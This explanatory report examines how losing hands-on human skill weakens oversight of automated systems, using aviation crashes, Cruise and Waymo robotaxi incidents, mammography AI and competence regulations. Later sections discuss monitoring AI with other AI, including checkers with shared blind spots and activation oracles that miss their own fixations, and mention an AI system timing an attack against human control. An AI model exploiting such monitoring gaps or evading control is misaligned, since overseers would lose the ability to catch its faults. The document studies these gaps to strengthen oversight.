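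California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The DMV complained that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had tried to play the full recording to officials, but a poor internet connection had disrupted it. The employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud. In 2024, Cruise admitted in a federal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

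Anyone who saw the full video could see what had happened, even if they couldn't drive, but the regulator had difficulty getting the recording. Engineers needed the car's internal data, which Cruise held, to find out why it moved off again. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over. The car was driverless, and an ordinary driver would probably have got out to look before moving it.

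Access was less of a problem in November 2026, because Waymo's mistakes happened in public. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A widely shared clip showed another incident, in which a Waymo car tried to get past a police traffic break, where officers slow or hold back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways under both its driverless-testing and deployment permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

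The DMV acted within six days of the incident on Route 101. Its officials could see that cars should not drive into a closed work zone, and could justify a restriction, using ordinary knowledge of the road that most adults in California have, without understanding Waymo's software. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides everywhere, including in states that the order did not cover, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

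Repairing the fault is harder, and Waymo's engineers have most of the competence for that. This was the second time in 2026 that the company had halted freeway rides in California over safety problems. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the issues, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV will have to judge whether it has. A few clean trips past a construction site would not be enough evidence, so officials will need data on many such encounters or tests they design themselves. They depend partly on Waymo for both, so they could face the same difficulty the FAA had with Boeing.

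### A mammography upgrade that confused the software

Faults in medical imaging software seldom cause a visible accident, so somebody has to look for them in the statistics. De Vries and colleagues did this in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2023). They ran a commercially available AI product on three years of stored mammograms from nearly 56,000 women in a British regional screening programme.

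At the threshold chosen in advance, the AI would have called back 48 percent of women for further tests, compared with 5 percent for the programme's own readers. Adjusting the threshold for the site lowered the AI's rate to 13 percent. The researchers also found that the AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. The upgraded machines produced slightly different images, so the AI needed a new threshold even though neither the AI nor the women being screened had changed.

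No woman was wrongly called back, because this was a test on old images. In a working clinic, someone who counted recalls every week could have noticed a threefold jump without being able to read a mammogram. A radiologist looking at one flagged image at a time might have attributed the flag to an unusually cautious system. But the researchers had to know which women had cancer to set the new threshold, and they still relied partly on radiologists and pathologists for that.

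If an upgrade made the AI miss one type of tumour but left its total number of recalls unchanged, the fault would be harder to catch because the weekly count would look normal. Some of the missed cancers might go undetected for years unless skilled readers were still checking the images independently. Monitoring that also tracks cancer detection, as Vara says its system does, should catch more of these faults than counting recalls alone.

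### The cases compared

We can't tell from these cases how often lost skill causes an accident, because all of them were chosen for something that went wrong. Before Air France 447, other crews lost their airspeed readings and stayed close to their flight path, but those flights get little attention. When a pilot takes over and lands normally, nobody publishes a long report. The cases also come mostly from aviation, where recorders and independent investigators make causes easier to find, so missing skill may go unnoticed more often in other fields. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a warning sign look more obvious than it was.

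| Case | Oversight that failed | Who had the needed competence | What else was lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Takeover, and earlier audit of pilots' skills | Few airline pilots, since hardly any practised by hand at cruising altitude | A clear message about airspeed and a consistent stall warning |
| Asiana 214 | Takeover and monitoring | Pilots used to visual approaches, possibly including the instructor on board | Timely intervention and a clear explanation of the automatic throttle |
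| 737 MAX crashes | Takeover | Some crews, including one at Lion Air | A second sensor and knowledge of MCAS |
| 737 MAX certification | Audit | Mainly Boeing's engineers | Independence, full briefings and rules covering the whole aircraft |
| Cruise | Audit, for three weeks | Anyone who could watch the full video; Cruise's engineers for the cause | Openness from the company |
| Waymo | Prevention of repeated errors; the regulator then acted quickly | Most drivers, to see the error; Waymo's engineers, to correct it | A lasting fix after the earlier halt |
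| Mammography AI | None in use; researchers found the fault in stored images | Researchers with access to recall figures and cancer outcomes | A threshold adjusted to the upgraded machines |

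## Oversight that does not depend on hands-on skill

People did not need to know how to read a mammogram to notice that the British screening AI's recalls had tripled. Examples like this support the view that it matters little who can still do a task by hand. People can learn to judge work they cannot do, statisticians can count how often a machine fails, and other machines can check far more of its output than people could. None of this helps with takeover, where a person has to do the task themselves, such as landing an aircraft. But if the view is right about case review and audit, a society could lose most of its hands-on competence and still find the faults in its AI systems.

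### Judging work without doing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the ability to do a field's work contributory expertise. *Interactional Expertise*, from the University of Waterloo's CoLab, defines interactional expertise as the ability to speak a field's language without being able to do its work. Collins's *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004) attributes it to sociologists who study scientists and to scientists themselves. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's book, places it above knowledge of a field's published papers, because someone who only reads the papers may not know which ones the field considers important.

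Collins and his colleagues tested for this ability with the imitation game, the forerunner of the Turing test. A judge questions two hidden people, one who has a certain ability and one who pretends to have it. When colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, judges could not tell them from people who had it, according to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). Judges more easily caught people who pretended to have perfect pitch. Colour-blind people grow up hearing everyone around them talk about colour, while people without perfect pitch seldom spend much time among those who have it.

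Collins also took the test himself, after decades of studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves. *Nature* reported in 2006 that nine researchers in the field compared his answers to seven questions with those of a real gravitational-wave physicist. Seven of the researchers could not decide which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The rules, as *Physics World* explains, excluded mathematical questions, even one of which might have exposed him.

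Collins tested conversation because committees often settle technical decisions by debate, as do some audits. Christopher Hart could chair the 737 MAX review without being an expert in certification, but he relied on colleagues from NASA and the aviation authorities.

Nobody in these games had to find a fault. A colour-blind electrician could talk about red and green wires as well as anyone and still connect the wrong one. Someone who has spent years among radiologists might notice that a report's conclusion does not follow from its findings, but would probably not see a tumour the report leaves out. Interactional expertise therefore seems more useful for audit, which involves a lot of argument over documents and data, than for reviewing a single scan. However, by Collins's account, Ribeiro and Lima (2016) either reject the idea of interactional expertise altogether or hold that deep understanding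 always requires practice.

People acquire interactional expertise by spending a long time with those who do the work. In his 2004 paper, Collins argues that a community's language depends on what its members' bodies can do, but that an individual can learn the language without those abilities. Colour-blind people can talk about red because most people around them see it. By the same reasoning, a country might manage with a few practising radiologists if enough engineers and officials spent time with them. It could not manage indefinitely with none, because although the last people to have learned from practitioners could teach others what they had heard, nobody could correct their mistakes or tell them how the work had changed.

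In driving, this dependence is hard to notice because so many people drive. An official who had never driven could still learn a lot from colleagues who drive to work. Collins and Evans even count driving in traffic as contributory expertise, though a reviewer in American Scientist thought this stretched the word too far.

### Crashes per million miles

Judging a system by statistics on its outcomes seems to require neither kind of expertise. Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers at 3.77. The taxis' rate is 82 percent lower, which comes to about 841 fewer injury crashes over that distance.

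Waymo's crashes are fairly easy to count, because American rules require the company to report every crash in which anyone claims an injury. The crash rate for human drivers is harder to estimate. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because this gives a rate per driver that can be compared with a taxi's. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed after 100 miles. Waymo then raises the human rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.

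These choices affect the result. If Waymo corrected for unreported crashes by dividing by 0.68, the human rate without that correction would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be 74 percent. That is still large, and outside researchers found a similar reduction. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a road-safety institute that American insurers fund, reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

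The IIHS researchers also compared crashes serious enough for an ordinary person to report to the police, and Waymo had 68 percent fewer of those. For this comparison, they reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent of them. Making that judgment takes familiarity with everyday driving, but not unusual driving skill. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish how many miles their cars drive.

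Human drivers supply the benchmark, but Waymo's calculations suggest that it doesn't depend on many people continuing to drive. Once the human record exceeds 100 million miles, more miles make the comparison hardly any more precise. Ten thousand people driving 10,000 miles each would provide that much in one year.

It would matter more who those 10,000 people were. They might be enthusiasts or rural residents without a taxi service, and their cars might do most of the steering. Today's benchmark has a similar problem because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would also like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. A regulator could keep using an old benchmark, but the benchmark would become less relevant as roads and cars changed. The regulator could instead compare each new version of the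 software with the previous one, which requires no human drivers. That would show whether a new version was more dangerous, but it wouldn't reveal a fault that every version shared.

### Cancers found and cancers missed

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. Because the assignment was random, the trial needed fewer adjustments. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the highest-scoring mammograms, and one read each of the others.

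*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings. They found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in a control group of almost the same size. False alarms were nearly equal, at 772 and 765.

That does not show how many cancers each group missed. To find out, the researchers waited for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one, after screening has failed to detect them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 cancers. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening caught:

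- AI-supported screening: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5 percent
- standard double reading: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8 percent

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it raised interval cancers by less than 20 percent. The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, with an uncertainty range from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. So the trial met its standard but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

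Skilled people produced all of these figures, although anyone with a calculator could check them. Pathologists examined tissue to establish who had cancer, and researchers went through the records of every woman called back. Sixteen breast radiologists read the mammograms. Eleven of them read more than 5,000 a year, and all but two had more than five years' experience in screening. They were told to read each image before turning on the software's marks. The trial therefore shows how well AI works with practised radiologists who look for themselves first, but not how well it would work with radiologists who had rarely read without it.

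The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. This kept them in practice at unaided reading, but it could also have biased the trial in the AI's favor. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that using AI made endoscopists search less carefully when they worked without it. If the same happened to these radiologists, the control group's results would have been worse. The published results show no sign of this, but the trial could not easily have detected it.

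A future trial might have no such control group. If every radiologist in a country had read scans with AI for ten years, researchers would have to retrain some of them to read without it, or compare the AI with old results from different machines and different patients. They could still test one AI system against another, which may be all a hospital choosing between products needs, but that would not show how either system compared with skilled radiologists working alone.

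Counting missed cancers is also slow. The trial's main results appeared in 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, and they apply to one version of the software on one manufacturer's machines. A hospital that upgraded its machines in the meantime would need a faster way to check whether the AI still worked.

### Where the right answers come from

All these methods need a reference standard. A biopsy is better than an opinion about an image, but a pathologist still has to interpret it, and Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong AI advice sometimes misled pathologists too. Doctors never take a biopsy for many findings on a chest X-ray, so Yu and colleagues used the average estimate of five experienced specialists. If such specialists came to rely on the AI being tested, some of its mistakes would enter the reference standard as right answers, and its measured accuracy would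 go up.

Experts make mistakes in answer keys even without any influence from AI. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for AI models, have errors in the official answers. If all of those answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 93.5 percent, while one that had learned the same errors could score 100. Correcting the key requires working out the right answers, which can be hard even for specialists. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, experts who had or were working towards doctorates scored 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves.

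Skilled people also have to explain a bad result. Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96 percent below the human benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48 percent below it. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. The taxis may brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, or people may simply keep running into the cars in front of them. To find out, someone has to study individual crashes and judge what a competent driver would have done. If interval cancers had risen in the Swedish trial, radiologists would have had to check the earlier images to see whether the tumours were visible, and whether the software had failed to mark them or a reader had dismissed the mark.

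This work requires few people. Five specialists were enough for Yu's experiment, and a few investigators could examine the worst crashes of a large fleet. Gaube and colleagues divide the work similarly, with developers monitoring a system against benchmarks and experts in the field evaluating its outputs. A small group of experts may be enough for audit, as in the example of the ten hospital sites, if they stay in practice and judge independently of the machine.

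### Machines that check machines

Software could take over much of the checking too. It can examine every output at any hour, whereas Bainbridge said a human monitor's attention fades after half an hour. It works best where correctness can be tested mechanically, as in a formal mathematical proof, where a program can verify each step. Anthropic gives a related reason for letting AI agents work on problems such as deception in AI models. Public benchmarks already measure deception, so judging the agents' success does not depend on a person's fallible opinion. But Anthropic also cites Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that such automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgement would let the agents' errors through.

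A second checker helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 percent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1 percent of faults get past both (0.1 × 0.1), but if they always miss the same ones, 10 percent do. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the figure is 5.5 percent (0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). An organisation that assumed the checkers were independent would then let through 5.5 times as many faults as it expected. It could not discover this by comparing their outputs, because when both miss a fault, they agree that nothing is wrong. It would need to test them on faults that someone had planted or had found in another way.

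Researchers have seen shared blind spots in an experiment with planted faults. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes work by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are language models trained to explain a model's internal signals. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other's fixation but was worse at detecting its own. The same pattern appeared with 20 models that each had a secret word. These results also support using varied checkers, since a checker built from a different model found what the related one missed. But varied checkers help less if developers train them on much of the same data.

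AI judges do less well where experts' judgement is the only test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so the model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

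*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that an AI judge can give scientific proposals scores close to the human average and still disagree with human reviewers about which proposals are better. AI judges came closest to the reviewers on clarity and detail, and differed more on novelty and feasibility. A model that disagrees with the reviewers may occasionally be right, since nobody has carried out all of these proposals to see which were better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that is good at doing research is also good at judging it.

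### Frequent faults and rare ones

These methods miss different kinds of fault, and each still needs some people who can do the work.

| Method | Faults it finds well | Faults it tends to miss | Who still needs hands-on competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning by people with interactional expertise | Weak arguments, untested assumptions | Faults that only a trained eye or hand would notice | The practitioners they learn from |
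| Outcome statistics | Frequent faults with a clear outcome, such as injuries or missed cancers | Rare faults, and new ones that nobody has thought to count | People who set the reference standard, supply the benchmark and explain bad results |
| Machine checkers | Known faults with a clear test, in any number | Faults the checker shares, and questions on which experts disagree | People who create the test cases and check the answers |

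Rare faults are hard to detect from crash statistics, even with Waymo's mileage. Suppose human drivers had a certain kind of catastrophic crash once every 100 million miles. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, they would have about 2.7 such crashes. A machine that was twice as dangerous would average about 5.4, but about one time in five it would have three or fewer and look no worse than human drivers. A skilled investigator might recognise the danger from a single crash, or from a near miss that never enters the injury statistics.

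New faults may not appear in crash statistics at all. The crash comparison uses a human benchmark for ordinary streets, so no one could have learned from it that Waymo's cars would drive into a construction closure on a freeway. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts similarly caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A new fault that does appear in the statistics may look ordinary. In a table of injury crashes, the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian would count as one more crash, and someone had to watch the video to see that the car had moved off with a person underneath it.

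When experts disagree about what counts as a fault, more data may not settle the matter. In the Swedish trial, the AI group had 68 in situ cancers (growths that have not yet spread into surrounding tissue) and the control group had 45. Some of these growths would never have harmed the woman, and treating them would do more harm than good. Hernström and colleagues found that about half of the increase was in the most aggressive grade and none in the least aggressive, which is reassuring. But pathologists had to assign those grades, and doctors still have to decide how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each dangerous cancer found early. Safety researchers in the TASTE study also had difficulty agreeing. Their estimated agreement before discussion was only 53 percent, so many pairs of proposals had no agreed expert verdict to check a machine against.

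## Rules and proposals for keeping skill in reserve

People still have to find the faults that statistics and machine checkers miss, but employers have weak reasons to keep those people in practice. Some regulators therefore set a minimum amount of practice, while others only encourage it. The European Union imposes a broader duty to put competent people in charge of oversight. A person can satisfy several of these rules without showing that they can do the task unaided.

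### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

Operators of American nuclear power reactors face the strictest of these rules. Under *Subpart F—Licenses* of the Code of Federal Regulations, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter to keep their licences active. That is 56 to 60 hours, or about a tenth of full-time work. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under a colleague's direction before resuming the job. Each licence is valid for only one plant, so shifts elsewhere do not count.

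Hours on shift are weak evidence of hands-on competence, because an operator may spend most of them monitoring. The tests and drills are more demanding. Every year, operators must pass an operating test in which they show that they can carry out a broad sample of the necessary actions. The standard training programme also lists 27 manoeuvres and failures. Operators practise 12 every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system. They can do much of this in a simulator. A plant can use a different programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves it.

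Senior operators at nuclear plants get credit for a drill if they direct someone else performing it, so they could go for years without handling the controls in a drill themselves. They still have to take the annual test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can run that test itself, and its inspectors aim to observe control-room work and training every quarter, though they may postpone a visit.

American airline pilots have a much simpler minimum. *Pilot qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly, and allows them to be done in an approved simulator. Pilots who fall short must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. According to Flying's *Comparing Currency*, airline pilots routinely use a simulator to requalify.

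This rule does not cover automation, so a pilot could satisfy it while switching on the autopilot shortly after each takeoff and switching it off just before each landing. The minimum also seems too low to preserve precise flying. The long-haul first officers whom Haslbeck and Hoermann tested averaged the equivalent of about seven landings in 90 days, more than twice the American minimum, yet they flew much less accurately than their short-haul colleagues. The rule may still prevent worse losses of skill among pilots who would otherwise go months without landing.

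### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

The FAA has relied on advice for ordinary passenger flights. In January 2013, after finding an increase in manual handling errors, it encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand and warned that relief crews on long flights might get little practice. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) also recommended that pilots sometimes hand-fly an entire departure and arrival, and that airlines let them do so with the flight director off. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which airlines are not legally required to follow, repeats much of this advice and adds that each pilot should be "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft".

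In both the 2017 and 2022 documents, the FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is reasonable, because the simulator studies show that recent practice helps but don't identify how much is enough. However, the same objection applies to the three-landing rule.

EASA, the European regulator, is more cautious. Its June 2025 bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, encourages airlines to include hand flying in training and, "when feasible", on passenger flights. EASA considers the American guidance open to extensive hand flying in normal operations, and wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully first. It also asks them to monitor flight data for any loss of precision when pilots hand-fly. The bulletin is voluntary, and EASA decided that the problem did not justify a binding safety directive.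 EASA acknowledges that some European airlines require full automation at all times except takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible. Such differences, which also appear between regions in IATA's survey, are to be expected when regulators leave the choice to airlines.

A regulator may learn little from giving advice. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US transport department's internal watchdog, the DOT Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported this figure. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, and only two had analysed their own data to determine how often their pilots flew by hand.

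Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to limit it to "low-threat" environments, which sounds much like the FAA's advice, but its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. An airline could therefore appear to follow the FAA's guidance while its pilots got almost no hand-flying practice.

Official proficiency tests did not ensure that pilots practised flying by hand. One pilot who conducted them for the FAA said that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake. None of the airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand. FAA inspectors also told the auditors that they did not know how to assess how well a pilot monitored the aircraft, apart from listening for the crew's spoken callouts.

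The Inspector General recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual training. The FAA agreed but said its 2013 training rule already dealt with the problem. The Inspector General was not satisfied, because the FAA had not explained how it knew the new training would be sufficient. Four years later, the FAA was still planning its survey of how airlines had responded to its advice.

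The 2013 rule made some practice compulsory, though airlines had until 2019 to comply. Pilots must now hand-fly certain manoeuvres in a simulator, including stall recovery and flight without reliable airspeed readings. The Air France 447 copilots had never trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Such a rule ensures that pilots practise handling a particular failure at least once. Requiring a set number of landings or encouraging practice in general cannot ensure this.

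### Competence in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to far more kinds of work, and its requirements are less specific. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people should maintain that competence once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage if the AI were unavailable. For example, Article 26 does not clearly forbid a hospital from assigning oversight to a fully qualified radiologist who has not read a scan without AI for five years.

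Knowing about automation bias may not help much either. Gan and Gan cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in which neither training nor instructions prevented the bias, even among experts.

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers and users of AI to make sure, as far as they can, that their staff have enough "AI literacy", meaning an understanding of AI systems and their risks. The 2026 amendments to the Act address this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. Someone could have plenty of AI literacy and still be unable to read a mammogram, so it is no substitute for hands-on competence.

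Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and Cooley, another law firm, says it took effect three days later. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the requirements will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Medical imaging software would normally be in the second group. The delay gives the EU time to decide what counts as evidence of competence, but hospitals will keep introducing software in the meantime without these requirements in force.

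The American practice rules and the Act's oversight duties concern people who operate or supervise a particular system. They help most when a person has to take over from the system, and they help somewhat when a person reviews individual cases. None of them requires the people who audit such systems to stay in practice.

### When a human overseer makes a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requirements like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and found two flaws. First, according to the available evidence, people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, and as a result, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm without dealing with its faults if everyone believes a person will catch the errors,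 and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

Experiments published since then support the first point. In Taib's experiment, for example, experienced mammogram readers using the software missed many cancers that they had found without it. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA left pilots to cope with the faulty software, which illustrates the second point.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review and approve that justification.

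The best reply is that Green's evidence counts more against untested oversight than against oversight in general. Reactor operators have to demonstrate the required actions every year, and a hospital could similarly test its radiologists on scans that the software is known to get wrong. If they caught enough of the errors, the hospital would have the kind of evidence Green asks for. Some systems also need a person regardless of the evidence, at least for now. If an aircraft's autopilot fails, a pilot still has to land the plane, whereas a government can choose not to use an algorithm that scores welfare claims.

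This reply does not justify requiring competence without testing it. Unless the EU or its member states add some test of unaided performance to Article 26, an organisation could comply by naming a qualified person, and the second flaw Green identifies would remain.

### A Strategic Human Capacity Reserve

Most existing rules protect one occupation from one kind of failure. A paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, treats the loss of skill as a strategic problem for whole societies. *Position: Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities* defines strategic resilience as a society's ability to keep power over critical systems relative to advanced AI. It proposes research into a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve.

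The proposal responds to deskilling and to supersession, in which AI develops abilities beyond those of any human expert. These trends make each other worse and, according to the paper, could together leave people disempowered in relation to AI.

Practice is a remedy for deskilling, but it helps much less with supersession. A reserve of radiologists can preserve what radiologists know today, but it cannot enable them to check a diagnosis based on patterns that no person has ever recognised. A reserve there might have to preserve the ability to run things in a simpler, slower way that people still understand. If people could operate an electricity grid by hand at reduced capacity, they would have some power over the software that normally runs it, even if they could not understand its decisions.

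The paper leaves three subjects for further study: threat modelling, skill measurement and policy development. The choice of threat affects almost everything else. A week-long outage of hospital software requires many people who can take over at once, while a hidden fault requires a few good auditors. The reserve would need to be ready all the time to counter an AI system that could time its own attack.

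Skill is difficult to measure in one person but easier to measure across a group. If 20 members of a reserve each took a 200-case test like the one in Gan and Gan's example, on different cases, the standard error of their average d' would be about 0.06 (0.25 ÷ √20), compared with 0.25 for one person. Gan and Gan's middle organisation had a d' of 1.645, which would fall to about 1.42 after two periods without practice. Testing the whole group before and after would probably detect that decline, while testing one member would not. A reserve could therefore find out whether its training works, but could not reliably identify which members have lost skill.

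Policy also involves deciding which skills to keep and who makes that choice. Gan and Gan describe a protocol by de la Chica Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) for organisations to use before automating a role. It puts a price on lost practical knowledge and reduced resilience, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out, so its results can favour keeping a role when the ordinary analysis would favour automating it. That might help an employer that bears the consequences of its own failures. It would do less about the shortage that Lovett predicts, because much of the cost of losing a profession's experts falls on other employers.

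### Who should keep the reserve

*The generative paradox* (2026) argues for a "sufficiently broad distribution of human capability" so that people can challenge AI systems independently and recover from failures. It warns that if novices only inspect finished AI output, existing experts will get most of the opportunities to develop expertise, though it presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing over time. Maintaining a broad distribution is expensive, and four kinds of institution could plausibly keep the skill.

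| Holder | Practice per person | Independence from developers | Reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, such as airlines and hospitals | High, if they set aside real work | Partial, since they rely on their supplier | Their own passengers or patients | Slower routine work |
| Regulators | Low, unless staff also keep working in the field | Legally separate, but often reliant on company data | The whole market | Specialists' salaries |
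| Universities and teaching hospitals | High in hospitals, lower elsewhere | Depends on who funds the research | Mostly large cities | Supervised cases and teaching time |
| Standing independent body | Low, unless members rotate through ordinary jobs | High, if public money pays for it | National or international | A new institution with little to do between failures |

Only operators can keep skill in reserve for taking over from automation, because whoever takes over has to be on board or on duty. A small central group could be enough for audits. Suppose a national programme screens a million women a year, and ten independent radiologists each read 5,000 of the examinations without software. Together they would read 5 percent of the examinations and see about 300 cancers, assuming six per 1,000 women. Each would get about as much practice as the busier readers in the Swedish screening trial.

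If those examinations were a random sample, the practice would also serve as an audit, because the group could count the cancers that its radiologists found and the software missed. But if the software failed across the whole country, the ten radiologists could discover the failure and still be unable to replace the software, because they would face 20 times their usual workload even with only one reader per examination.

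A full-time auditor faces a different problem because auditing takes the place of practice. An accident investigator who used to fly, or a regulator who used to read scans, eventually has no recent experience, despite a long career. Members who spent part of each month working in an ordinary cockpit or clinic would avoid this. They would need conflict-of-interest rules, since their other employer might use the product they were auditing. The 737 MAX panel, which borrowed specialists from several countries for a few months, is a precedent for sharing experts across borders, though it met only after two crashes.

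Regulators have the widest reach and the legal power to demand data, but they compete with industry for staff. One worry is that the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, relies on expertise from the firms it regulates. The AI Act gives some grounds for this worry, because Article 55 requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for harm to evaluate those models themselves. The Office therefore often starts from evidence that a developer produced.

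The Act also gives the Office ways to avoid that dependence. Article 68 sets up a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers, and Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office could plausibly still rely on the companies' expertise, but the law does not force it to. Better evidence than the size of its staff would be how many tests its own people or independent experts had designed, and how often those tests had revealed a fault that the developer had not reported. Whether the Office relies on the companies matters more now because the 2026 amendments expand its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

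### Whether practice sessions, mixed fleets and simulators work

The most obvious remedy is to have people do some of their work without AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) tested this idea in a computer simulation of 100 people. Human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, settled at 0.16 with no required practice, 0.22 when people did 10 percent of tasks without AI, 0.31 at 20 percent, 0.42 at 30 percent and 0.53 at 40 percent. Only the last exceeded 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient. The paper describes the returns as increasing with each step, but the last two steps each added 0.11.

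The closest real evidence, Budzyń's Polish study, is less encouraging. The endoscopists still did nearly half of their counted colonoscopies without AI, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Endoscopists who search less carefully on days without AI might need feedback on what they miss more than they need extra practice.

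Unaided work also uses up some of the time that automation saves. If 5 percent of examinations in the Swedish trial's AI group had gone back to ordinary double reading, the saving in readings would have fallen from 44 percent to about 42 percent. If 40 percent had gone back, it would have fallen to about 26 percent. In Gan and Gan's model, guaranteeing that staff catch at least half of all errors during an interruption raises the cost by about 15 percent with the best checker and not at all with the two weaker ones.

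Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that long-haul pilots also fly in the short-haul fleet. This would probably help, but they did not test it by moving pilots between fleets. American rules could work against the idea, because the FAA can relax the three-landing requirement for aircraft it considers closely related, and an airline with a mixed fleet might then ask for fewer landings on each type.

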